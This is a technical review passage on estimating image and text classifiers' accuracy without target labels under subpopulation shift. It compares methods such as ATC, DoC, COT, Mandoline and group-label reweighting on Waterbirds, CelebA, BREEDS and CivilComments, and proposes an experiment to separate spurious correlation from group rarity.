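Yu and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures, which is plausible, but PACS differs from Waterbirds and CelebA in more than the missing correlation. In CelebA, 85% of training faces are not blond, which pulls a classifier toward the wrong answer on blond faces, while none of PACS's seven categories dominates. A network's confidence can fall as low as 14% with seven classes, but only to 50% with two. In PACS, the target style is also missing from training, and the shift affects every category. Finally, the PACS scores are less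 noisy than a single ρ from 30 networks because they average over four target styles, each with its own 30 networks.

CheXpert is weak evidence against their conclusion. Yang and colleagues found almost no spurious correlation in their version of the dataset, yet ATC, NI and agreement did even worse there than on Waterbirds or CelebA.

The PACS test also can't clear the methods it left out, such as COT and COTT.

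### Subtypes that were missing from training

One can test the effect of an unfamiliar group alone by keeping every class in the target and planting no misleading attribute. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) builds such datasets by merging ImageNet's classes into broader ones, such as "dog", and randomly dividing the original classes in each, such as dog breeds, between source and target. Every broad class has the same number of subtypes, so the class proportions don't change.

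They grouped the classes using WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, but had to revise it by hand because it puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". To check that the new subtypes were recognisable, they showed people pictures from two unnamed classes and asked them to sort pictures of the new subtypes into the same two groups. People were almost as accurate as they were with familiar subtypes, while networks lost more than 30% in most cases. But networks that were more accurate on familiar subtypes were also more accurate on new ones, unlike on Waterbirds, where higher source accuracy can go with lower worst-group accuracy.

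Garg and colleagues measured estimation errors on four BREEDS datasets, using a DenseNet-121 and temperature scaling. These are mean absolute errors in percentage points:

| Dataset | Subtypes per class | ATC, familiar | ATC, new | Average confidence, familiar | Average confidence, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 20 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| Entity-30 | 8 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 14.3 | 26.3 |
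| Living-17 | 4 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| Nonliving-26 | 4 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 16.1 | 29.9 |

Without temperature scaling, average confidence was off by 36 to 44 points on new subtypes. DoC and the disagreement between two networks did only slightly better than scaled average confidence.

Each figure averages 99 target sets, most of which contain artificially damaged images, so the errors for new subtypes include the effect of damage. The familiar subtypes went through the same kinds of damage, so the difference between the columns better measures the error that new subtypes add. For ATC, that difference is 2 to 3 points on the two Entity datasets and 7 to 8 on Living-17 and Nonliving-26, where each class has only four subtypes to divide between source and target. The reason may be that a network that has seen more kinds of dog is better at handling a new kind, though the four tasks also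 differ in other ways.

Correcting an estimate on familiar subtypes helps only partly. Garg and colleagues fitted a regression from DoC's estimates to true accuracy, using labelled Living-17 images of familiar subtypes, damaged in various ways. On new subtypes, the regression reduced DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had a lower error of 10.2 points without the regression.

COTT's low errors on Entity-30 and Nonliving-26 are also good evidence that an unfamiliar group isn't what reverses its rankings on the worst groups.

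### Confidence on unseen subtypes

Mean absolute errors don't show whether an estimate was too high or too low. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) compares confidence and accuracy directly. The study trained up to five architectures from scratch on each of five datasets and tested them on familiar and unseen subtypes. On the unseen subtypes, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on CIFAR-100, on a set of 25 broad ImageNet classes, and on two BREEDS tasks, but by only 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist, where the classes are biological orders and the subtypes are species. Average confidence fell by 2 to 16 points across the study.

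The table gives their ResNet-50 results in per cent. The last two columns, calculated from the others with the familiar subtypes as the source, show how many percentage points too high each estimate would be on unseen subtypes.

| Dataset | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unseen | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, unseen | Average confidence too high by | DoC too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
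| ImageNet, 25 classes | 91.0 | 60.7 | 93.4 | 82.3 | 21.6 | 19.2 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 | 56.8 | 93.4 | 84.4 | 27.6 | 23.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0 | 45.3 | 88.1 | 71.8 | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders | 76.2 | 63.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 19.3 | 8.9 |

A classifier's confidence can exceed its accuracy by about 20 points or more on an unfamiliar group, even when nobody has planted a spurious attribute and all the classes are present.

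Damaging images can lower a model's confidence more than unseen subtypes do, even when the loss of accuracy is the same. Su and colleagues applied 15 kinds of damage, at five strengths each, to the familiar images, and interpolated to the strength at which each kind reduced accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did. Averaged over the four datasets in the table, confidence fell by 17.3 points on the damaged images and by 9.9 on the unseen subtypes. With an average accuracy loss of about 28.5 points, DoC would overestimate accuracy by about 11 points on the damaged images and 19 on the unseen subtypes. This helps explain why methods that do well on blurred and noisy photographs can do poorly when the population changes.

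That contrast may be smaller for the networks in the Waterbirds and CelebA tests, since nearly all of them are pretrained. When Su and colleagues used an ImageNet-pretrained network on the 25 ImageNet classes, confidence fell by 0.52 points for each point of accuracy lost on unseen subtypes, and by 0.56 on damaged images. When they trained the same architecture from scratch, confidence fell by 0.37 points on unseen subtypes and 0.76 on damaged images. Pretraining made confidence more responsive to unseen subtypes, but the network was still over-confident on them.

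Among the 25 ImageNet classes, over-confidence on unseen subtypes was lower for classes with more subtypes in the training data (ρ = −0.82). The network had trained on 117 kinds of dog, and its accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 96.0% on new ones. It had trained on three kinds of big cat, and its accuracy on others fell from 96.0% to 5.3%, close to random guessing, while its average confidence was about 86%. Variety also helped without additional images. In a controlled test with a fixed number of training images per class, raising the number of subtypes from one to four shrank the gap in calibration error between familiar and unseen subtypes from 31 to 23 points.

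Results like the one for big cats also suggest that these datasets may contain spurious attributes. Three kinds of big cat may share a coat pattern or a habitat that others lack, and a network could learn to rely on that shared feature instead. BREEDS has no planted attribute that systematically points to the wrong class, but it could still contain accidental shortcuts like these.

A clearer difference from the worst groups is that correct predictions on unseen subtypes still tended to have higher confidence than wrong ones. For ResNet-50, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 93% to 78% on the 25 ImageNet classes, and stayed at 75% or above on the other datasets in the table. Among blond men, by contrast, Jones and colleagues found that more confident predictions were more often wrong. With two classes, this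 reversal tends to occur when accuracy falls below 50%, but on Nonliving-26 confidence stayed informative even though accuracy was below that level. The number of classes may therefore account for part of the contrast.

A spurious feature could account for the rest, because a classifier that has learned one also bases its uncertainty on it (*Active Learning of Robust Models*, 2026).

### CivilComments, with both classes present

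In CivilComments, errors depend on the group, and the target contains both classes. The task is to recognise toxic comments, but classifiers can wrongly label a comment as toxic because it mentions a demographic group. For example, *Fisher-Glass Learning (2026)* reports a classifier that correctly labelled only 44.0% of non-toxic comments mentioning "black" and 60.1% of those mentioning "muslim".

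Yu and colleagues ranked 30 models on the full test set of 133,782 comments. They didn't run NI, because it is less obvious how to alter a text slightly without changing its meaning. The other nine methods had these correlations:

| Method | ρ |
|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.818 |
| ATC | 0.806 |
| COTT | 0.537 |
| MDE | 0.496 |
| MaNo | 0.454 |
| DoC | −0.096 |
| COT | −0.350 |
| Nuclear norm | −0.779 |
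| Dispersion score | −0.850 |

Their table counts three effective methods for this dataset, but only two of these scores exceed 0.7.

The success of ATC and agreement doesn't show that they work when an attribute is misleading, because the target also includes comments where it isn't. Both methods also use each model's accuracy on labelled source data. If the target is much like the source, ATC's estimate will be close to that accuracy, which probably ranks the models well already. COTT, which came third, also uses source accuracy. COT doesn't, and apparently neither does the benchmark's version of DoC. The use of source accuracy would therefore explain most of the order in the upper half of the table, but confirming this would require the ranking by source accuracy alone.

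These scores are higher when predictions are spread more evenly across classes, which is consistent with the two strong reversals. Suppose that 10% of comments are toxic. One model flags 8% of all comments, 5% correctly and 3% wrongly. It misses the other 5% that are toxic, so its error rate is 8%. Another model flags 16% of all comments, 7% correctly and 9% wrongly, and misses 3%, so its error rate is 12%. If both models are fully certain of their predictions, the first gets a nuclear norm score of 0.88 and the second, less accurate model gets 0.93. This example involves no misleading attribute, and the target data contains both classes.

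Deng and colleagues found a related weakness on ImageNet photographs, which had no planted attribute. When they made the class sizes unequal, scores based only on the spread of predictions correlated weakly and noisily with accuracy at every level of imbalance they tried.

Garg and colleagues used more specific targets, 18 subsets of CivilComments defined by whether a comment mentions each of eight demographic identities. The mean absolute error was 7.1 points for ATC, 11.0 for average confidence and 16.7 for the disagreement between two networks. On the other three WILDS datasets they tested, ATC's error was at most 4.6 points. Estimates can therefore be far off when the mix of identities changes, even with both classes present. These subsets also differ in topic and in how common toxicity is, so the errors can't all be attributed to a spurious correlation.

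### What each factor explains

A target with only one class is enough to reverse COT and COTT and to make the nuclear norm and dispersion scores penalise the best networks. When both classes are present, unequal class sizes can also make these two scores misleading. These failures would occur even without a spurious attribute.

An unfamiliar group is enough to make average confidence and DoC overestimate accuracy by 20 points or more, and to raise ATC's error. BREEDS is an extreme case because its target subtypes are missing from training, not just rare, so it is uncertain how much of this overconfidence carries over to Waterbirds and CelebA.

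The misleading attribute remains the most likely cause of the poor rankings by ATC, NI and agreement on Waterbirds, because it misleads different networks in the same way, even after small changes to the image. On CelebA, the rarity of blond hair is a serious alternative explanation, because balancing the classes helped so much there. Liang and colleagues varied only the strength of a correlation, but they measured its effect on accuracy, not on accuracy estimates.

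### An experiment that would separate them

The missing experiment would cross two factors: whether the attribute is correlated with the label in training, and whether the target contains one class or both. It should keep the target group equally rare in every condition. Giving half of each class a land background would remove the correlation, but it would make waterbirds on land common.

Waterbirds makes it easy to separate the rare group from the spurious attribute because its images are composites. The standard training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water. An experimenter could swap those two numbers and keep the waterbirds unchanged, so that about 95% of both classes are on water. Waterbirds would then make up about 23% of the birds on either background. The background would carry almost no information about the label, but the training set would still have only 56 waterbirds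 on land.

| Training data | Target with one class | Target with both classes |
|---|---|---|
| Background fits the label in 95% of images | 642 waterbirds on land | The same 642, plus 2,255 landbirds on water |
| About 95% of both classes on water | 642 waterbirds on land | The same 642, plus 2,255 landbirds on land |

The standard test set already contains all of these images. In both rows, the two groups in the two-class target have 184 and 56 training images, and 22% of that target is waterbirds. The validation data should follow the training proportions in each row, which the validation data in the standard Waterbirds split does not.

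If ATC, NI and agreement rank networks badly only in the top row, the misleading background is the cause. If they also rank them badly in the bottom row, rarity alone is enough to cause the failure. COT should reverse the ranking in both one-class cells and recover in the two-class cells. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds would show how much the base rate contributes.

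Nobody appears to have run this experiment on accuracy estimates, though some studies include parts of the design. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift (2021)* describes a framework that varies a spurious correlation separately from whether some attribute values are rare or absent in training. This framework could supply the two rows of the table.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on alarms, which only have to detect that a classifier has become less accurate. In a synthetic task, they either rotated the boundary between the classes, which causes errors, or moved the inputs along the boundary by a matched amount, which doesn't. Their alarm detected the harmful shift more reliably as the shift grew. It stayed near chance for small harmless shifts, but large ones also set it off. They also varied the share of minority images in Waterbirds,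 and detection improved as the classifier lost more accuracy. They didn't vary the training correlation or compare one-class with two-class targets.

A useful version would need a more varied pool than 30 networks of six kinds. With 100 distinct networks, a ρ of 0.5 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.64, narrow enough to distinguish ATC's typical score on a PACS category from its score on Waterbirds. The same runs would also give the signed estimation error in every cell for methods that output an accuracy, without more labels.

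## What extra information makes an estimate usable

No method can estimate target accuracy without assumptions, and assuming subpopulation shift helps only when combined with some information about the groups. The most useful information is a group label for every source image.

### Group labels on the source data

With group labels, anyone can measure the accuracy A_g in each source group. Only the groups' shares of the target, β_g, are then missing, and one can find them by treating each group as a class in label-shift estimation:

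1. Train a second classifier on the source images to predict the group.
2. On the validation data, record C_jg, the share of images from group g that this classifier assigns to group j.
3. On the unlabelled target, record q_j, the share of images that it assigns to group j.
4. Solve the equations q_j = Σ C_jg β_g, summing over g, for the shares β_g.
5. Estimate the target accuracy as Σ β_g A_g.

The group classifier can make many mistakes, because step 2 measures its error rates, and these carry over to the target when the distribution of images within each group stays the same. But it must confuse different groups in different ways. More generally, the groups' input distributions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If photographs of waterbirds on land looked exactly like photographs of landbirds on land, no amount of data would be enough to estimate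 each group's share of the target.

CelebA gives a worked example, simplified to blond men and everybody else. The ERM network listed in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting* gets 46.9% of blond men and 95.3% of all faces right, so it gets 95.7% of everybody else right. Suppose that a detector flags 80% of blond men and 2% of other people, and that it flags 25.4% of the target. Then

0.80β + 0.02(1 − β) = 0.254,

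so blond men make up 30% of the target, and the estimated accuracy is 0.3 × 46.9 + 0.7 × 95.7, or 81.1%. Reusing the source accuracy would have given an estimate 14 points too high. With only 182 blond men in the validation set, the standard error of their accuracy is 3.7 points, which adds about 1.1 points of uncertainty to the estimate. The simplified version also assumes that everybody else keeps the same mix of blond women, non-blond women and non-blond men. Solving for all four groups removes that assumption.

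A poor detector makes the estimate much noisier. If it flagged only 10% of blond men, a one-point error in the target's flag rate would shift the estimated share by 12.5 points and the estimated accuracy by 6 points. With the better detector, the same error shifts the estimated accuracy by 0.6 points.

Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, also treat each pair of label and background as a class. They choose the group shares that make a mixture of the source groups best match the target images. They assume the background of every target image is known, so they can handle land and water photographs separately.

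Their method also covers a group that is missing from the source altogether. Suppose that the source has landbirds on water but no waterbirds on water. Let A be the classifier's accuracy on landbirds on water, b their share of the target's water photographs, and u the share of those photographs that the classifier labels "waterbird". For a count of errors, their formula reduces to

accuracy on water photographs = u + b(2A − 1).

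Kumar's accuracies are 77.8% for landbirds on water and 93.6% for waterbirds on water. With equal numbers of both, u is 57.9% and the formula correctly gives 85.7% without using the 93.6%. The difficulty is finding b, for which Ying and colleagues need a kind of image that occurs among landbirds on water but never among waterbirds on water. They tested an adapted classifier's predictions on Waterbirds, but not accuracy estimates for a fixed classifier.

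### A test on Waterbirds

Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, compared estimated with measured performance on Waterbirds. They trained on the 4,795 standard training images and used the 6,993 validation and test images as the target. Their method needs the background of each target image, but not the bird's class. It weights each training image by exp(α_y + β_y a), where y is the class and a is the background. With two classes and two backgrounds, this gives each of the four groups its own weight.

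The weights are provably identifiable under two conditions. The source probability of "waterbird" must never be exactly 0 or 1, and on each background it must vary with the rest of the image. The image must therefore contain some information about the bird beyond what the background gives.

They estimated AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen waterbird gets a higher score than a randomly chosen landbird:

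| Method | Estimated AUC | Measured AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for the shift | 0.932 | 0.786 | 0.929 to 0.972 |
| Earlier reweighting method | 0.847 | 0.925 | 0.839 to 0.959 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.885 to 0.967 |

Without a correction, the estimate was far too high, and its narrow interval missed the true value. But each method also adapted the classifier to the target, so each row describes a different classifier, and part of the improvement may come from a classifier that is easier to evaluate. AUC does not depend on the threshold that turns a score into a decision, so a classifier with a good AUC can still have poor accuracy.

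*Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2022) had already used weights of this kind to evaluate and select models on Waterbirds and BREEDS. Cheng and colleagues consider their own conditions milder and easier to check. *Estimation with missing not at random binary outcomes via exponential tilts* (2025) does not use the background labels on Waterbirds, but its aim is to predict the birds' classes.

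All of this fails if the data within the groups changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this by altering the minority groups, for instance by changing the mix of species in the Waterbirds minority group. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of PDE, an existing training method, dropped by about 34.7%. If accuracy on blond men fell by 30 points and they made up 30% of the target, reweighting with the old group accuracies would overestimate overall accuracy by 9 points.

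### Slices written by hand

Often nobody has labelled the groups, but someone has an idea of what might change. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, let users write "slicing functions", short rules that answer yes or no about an input, such as whether a sentence contains "not". Mandoline compares how often each combination of answers g occurs in the source and in the target, and weights the source examples by

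w = p_target(g) / p_source(g).

The accuracy estimate is the weighted share of correct predictions. Users can also state how reliable each rule is, and the method corrects the weights accordingly.

In Mandoline's CelebA test, the classifier distinguished men from women, and the share of blurry photographs rose from 1% to 30%. A ResNet-50 was right on 97.5% of sharp photographs and 91% of blurry ones. Using the dataset's "blurry" annotation as its only slice, Mandoline estimated accuracy with a mean absolute error of 0.16 points, compared with 0.53 for the best standard reweighting method and 1.74 for no adjustment. This result shows that the procedure works when a recorded attribute becomes more common, but the test did not cover the correlation between gender and blond hair.

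That correlation is harder to handle because Mandoline assumes that p(y|x) stays fixed. If "land background" is the only slice for Waterbirds and the target is the 642 waterbirds on land, Mandoline would put all the weight on land photographs, nearly all of which show landbirds. The estimate would be 99% with Kumar's group accuracies and the training proportions, or 90% with the standard validation set. The true accuracy is 57%. Both estimates are too high because the slice describes the background correctly but doesn't capture the change from landbirds to waterbirds.

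A language test comes closer to this problem. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In SNLI, the source dataset, the answer is almost always yes when the second sentence uses only words from the first, and just 1.7% of such pairs are exceptions. In the target, HANS, every pair has this overlap and half are exceptions. Chen, Goel and colleagues moved 1% of HANS into the source and added slices one at a time:

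| Slices used | Mean error, in points |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | 16.9 |
| + a rough rule for "does not follow" | 11.8 |
| + sentence structure | 6.9 |
| + the classifier's uncertainty | 5.9 |
| + the output of a model that tells source from target | 0.6 |

The word-overlap slice captures the spurious attribute but still leaves an error of 17 points. The next slice helps because it is a rough proxy for the label, which brings the slices closer to the real groups. The final error is impressively low, but the researchers could see the error fall because they had the target labels. Someone without those labels wouldn't know whether to stop at the first row or the last.

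*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) drops the assumption that p(y|x) is fixed. It allows the labels and a few features to shift together, a setting called sparse joint shift. Its method, SEES, identifies which features have shifted. Label shift is a special case of sparse joint shift. A change in the proportions of the four Waterbirds groups is also a special case if the background is recorded as a feature, but raw pixels don't come with that feature.

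### Calibration within groups

If a classifier were calibrated within every group, its average confidence would be a valid estimate of accuracy on any mixture of the groups, because the estimation error in each group would be zero. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a version of this condition. It requires confidence to match accuracy at every confidence level within each group in a given collection, and the groups may overlap. For example, if the groups were men, women, old people, young people and people with glasses, average confidence would remain correct on any mixture of them.

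Recalibration helps less with spurious correlations because it can only use what is visible in the input. It can treat men and women separately, but not blond men and other men, since hair colour is what the classifier has to predict. Only 2.2% of the men in CelebA's validation set are blond. A classifier that calls every man "not blond" with 97.8% confidence is perfectly calibrated among men, yet wrong about every blond man. Calibration by gender keeps the estimate accurate when the share of men changes, but not when the share of blond people among men changes.

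Zero error is also possible on the label-based groups if the score doesn't have to be a probability. In the earlier CelebA example, solving for the share of blond men and reweighting gives the same answer as counting each flagged face as 0.34 correct and each unflagged face as 0.97 correct. These scores average to the true accuracy for blond men and for everyone else separately. If the detector found only 40% of blond men, a flagged face would have to count as −0.30. Ordinary recalibration can't produce this score because a confidence can't be negative.

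### Bounds when nobody knows the groups

Without group labels, one can still ask how bad accuracy could get. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the source. The user chooses attributes Z that may define a subpopulation, such as age and race. If μ(Z) is the expected loss given those attributes, the worst-case loss is the average of μ(Z) over the α of the data where it is highest:

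W_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] }.

Li and colleagues cannot observe μ(Z) directly, so they estimate it by training a model on one part of the labelled data to predict the loss from Z. They then take the tail average on the other part, correcting for errors in the fitted model. They also look for the smallest α at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable, which serves as a certificate of robustness. The calculation does not use the target's images. The target only has to be an allowed subpopulation, so no value of Z may be more than 1/α times as common there as in the source.

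With Kumar's accuracies, the Waterbirds training proportions and the four groups as Z, the guarantees are:

| Smallest subpopulation considered, α | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 97.0% |
| 25% | 89.5% |
| 10% | 83.3% |
| 5% | 73.0% |
| 1.2% | 57.3% |

The guarantee depends heavily on Z. At α = 1.2%, if Z is only the background, the worst subpopulation consists of water photographs and the guarantee is 91.3%, far above the true accuracy on waterbirds on land. If Z is the entire image and its label, the worst 1.2% can contain only misclassified images, so the guarantee is 0%. Avoiding both results requires knowing which attributes matter, and that knowledge is most of what group labels would have provided. Li and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that doses the blood thinner Warfarin and with the image model CLIP, not with Waterbirds or CelebA.

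Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, do use the target's images. A classifier's target error equals its source error plus the difference between its disagreement with the true labels on the target and on the source. That difference is unknown without labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic, a second classifier that agrees with the original one on the source as much as possible and disagrees with it on the target as much as possible. If the true labels differ from the classifier's predictions no more sharply than the critic does, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

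target error ≤ source error + (critic's disagreement on target − critic's disagreement on source) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)],

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples.

They tested the bound on 11 image datasets. The critic was a linear function of the classifier's logits or of its internal features. Coverage in the table is the share of shifts on which the true error was no higher than the predicted error. The figures exclude networks trained to make source and target features indistinguishable.

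| Method | Mean absolute error, in points | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.7 | 30.0% |
| COT | 6.9 | 25.6% |
| Bound from logits | 15.0 | 98.9% |
| Bound from features | 28.1 | 100% |

Rosenfeld and Garg predicted that the bound would be less reliable for the networks left out of the table, because their training also limits what a critic can do. Coverage of the logit bound on those networks was only 75%.

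The 11 datasets include four from BREEDS but neither Waterbirds nor CelebA, and a spurious attribute could break the assumption. The invented classifier with a background strength of 3 is wrong on 4% of the source and 69% of waterbirds on land. A linear critic given only the classifier's output can reach a discrepancy of at most 46 points, so with unlimited data the bound would cap the error at 50%. If the critic is given the bird and the background separately, the bound rises only to 53%. Many of these waterbirds resemble source landbirds, so a linear critic can't disagree with the classifier on enough of them without also disagreeing on much of the source.

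Real features may help more. Ghaznavi and colleagues got 83.3% worst-group accuracy by retraining only a network's last layer, so a linear function close to the true labels can exist even when the original classifier relies on the background. However, with the standard Waterbirds sets of 1,199 validation and 642 target images, the square-root term alone adds 10.6 points at δ = 0.01.

### Using confidence to choose between classifiers

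Confidence can be a poor estimate of accuracy and still help to choose between classifiers. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes COSMOS, a method that decides which of several differently trained classifiers to use for each part of the target data. COSMOS first recalibrates every classifier on source data so that all have similar calibration errors. It then groups the target images by their logits into clusters of about 50 images and, for each cluster, uses the classifier with the highest average confidence.

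On Waterbirds, the classifiers included an ERM network and one trained with JTT, which trains a second time with more weight on examples that a first network got wrong. The CelebA classifiers also included LISA, which trains on blends of examples. Chen, Lee and colleagues averaged accuracy over test sets with between 0% and 100% majority examples and over the individual groups:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
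|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.2% | 79.4% |
| JTT | 90.7% | 84.9% |
| COSMOS without clusters | 90.4% | 88.1% |
| COSMOS with clusters | 91.7% | 91.0% |

LISA alone reached 89.9% on CelebA, so the gain over the best single classifier was about one point on each dataset. In another test, COSMOS chose among six JTT networks with different training settings. For each Waterbirds subpopulation, the network it chose most often was the most accurate or nearly so.

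These results are better than the weak rankings in ODP-Bench would suggest. One likely reason is that ODP-Bench compares ERM networks, which may all misclassify the same birds with high confidence, while COSMOS can compare an ERM network with one that relies less on the background. The derivation of COSMOS assumes that class proportions stay fixed, but the method also did well on single groups, where they change. COSMOS doesn't output an accuracy, so a hospital couldn't use it to check whether even the best available classifier is good enough.

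### Labelling a small sample

A random sample of labelled target images gives an unbiased estimate under any shift, and its uncertainty is easy to calculate. The half-width of an approximate 95% interval is 1.96√(A(1 − A)/n), where A is the accuracy and n the number of labels:

| Labels | Interval at 50% accuracy | Interval at 80% accuracy | Mean absolute error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
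| 50 | ± 13.9 points | ± 11.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | ± 9.8 points | ± 7.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 500 | ± 4.4 points | ± 3.5 points | 1.8 points |

The average errors in the last column are a fairer comparison with unlabelled methods than the ± 14 point interval, because the published errors of those methods are also averages. Even at 50% accuracy, where sampling error is largest, 50 labels give a smaller average error than ATC did on the unseen subtypes of all four BREEDS datasets (6.6 to 18.3 points), and a slightly smaller one than COTT's 5.9 points on Entity-30. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, matching COTT's error of 1.7 points would take about 500 labels. Labelling is therefore more worthwhile when the population has changed than when the images are only noisy or blurred.

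Fifty labels should also be enough to rank networks well when their accuracies vary widely. Yang and colleagues' three Waterbirds networks were roughly 20 points apart in accuracy on waterbirds on land. If a larger pool were equally spread out, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy would still be about 0.9, even with a sampling error of 7 points per network. The best unlabelled method on Waterbirds, DoC, had a ρ of 0.825. Ranking networks that differ by only two or three points would take far more labels.

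The same target labels can give a narrower interval if group accuracies from the source are available. Suppose again that blond men make up 30% of a target and that someone labels 100 random faces with hair colour and gender. Counting the classifier's correct answers on those faces gives an interval of ± 7.7 points. Using the faces only to estimate the share of blond men, and taking the two group accuracies from the source, gives ± 4.9 points, including the uncertainty from the 182 validation faces. The narrower interval is valid only if blond men in the target resemble those in the source. The same 100 labels allow a rough check of this, but only about 30 of the faces would be blond men, so the check would detect only a large change.

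### Training that evens out the groups

A classifier's accuracy on any mixture lies between its accuracies on its worst and best groups, so closing that gap limits how wrong an estimate can be. Chen, Lee and colleagues report all four groups for two of their Waterbirds networks:

| Group | ERM | JTT |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Landbirds on water | 76.1% | 86.8% |
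| Waterbirds on land | 76.8% | 87.6% |

For the ERM network, the possible accuracies span 23 points, so guessing the midpoint could be wrong by up to 11.6 points. For JTT, the span is 9 points and the largest possible error is 4.3. Guessing the midpoint requires no unlabelled target images. On CelebA, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting* reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% for group DRO. Without knowing the other groups' accuracies, a guess of 94.5%, halfway between that and 100%, would be within 5.6 points of the truth on every mixture of the groups. For ERM, whose worst-group accuracy is 46.9%, a guess made the same way could be off by 27 points. These limits come from accuracies measured on finite samples, and they hold only while the groups stay the same.

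The direct evidence on whether the training method affects estimation is much weaker. Yu and colleagues trained networks on PACS with four alternatives to ERM. RSC hides the features that a network relies on most, Mixup trains on blends of two images, SWAD averages a network's weights over the course of training, and CORAL makes features from different visual styles statistically similar. The published average ρ rose with all four, but it counts a weaker MDE as an improvement. The last column reverses MDE's sign:

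| Training method | Published average ρ | Average with MDE reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.553 | 0.700 |
| RSC | 0.595 | 0.738 |
| Mixup | 0.620 | 0.757 |
| SWAD | 0.569 | 0.695 |
| CORAL | 0.569 | 0.693 |

The gains from SWAD and CORAL disappear. Most of the remaining gains come from a few large increases, such as MaNo's from 0.489 to 0.788 with RSC and COT's from 0.498 to 0.804 with Mixup. Agreement ranked the networks slightly worse with each of the four alternatives than with ERM. None of the four balances groups, and PACS has no planted spurious attribute, so the comparison can't show how group DRO would affect estimates on blond men.

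Group DRO could make networks harder to rank, even if it made the absolute estimates much better. Once every network in a pool does well on the worst group, the differences between them are small. On CelebA's 180 blond men, for example, networks that score 88% and 90% differ by about four correctly classified faces.
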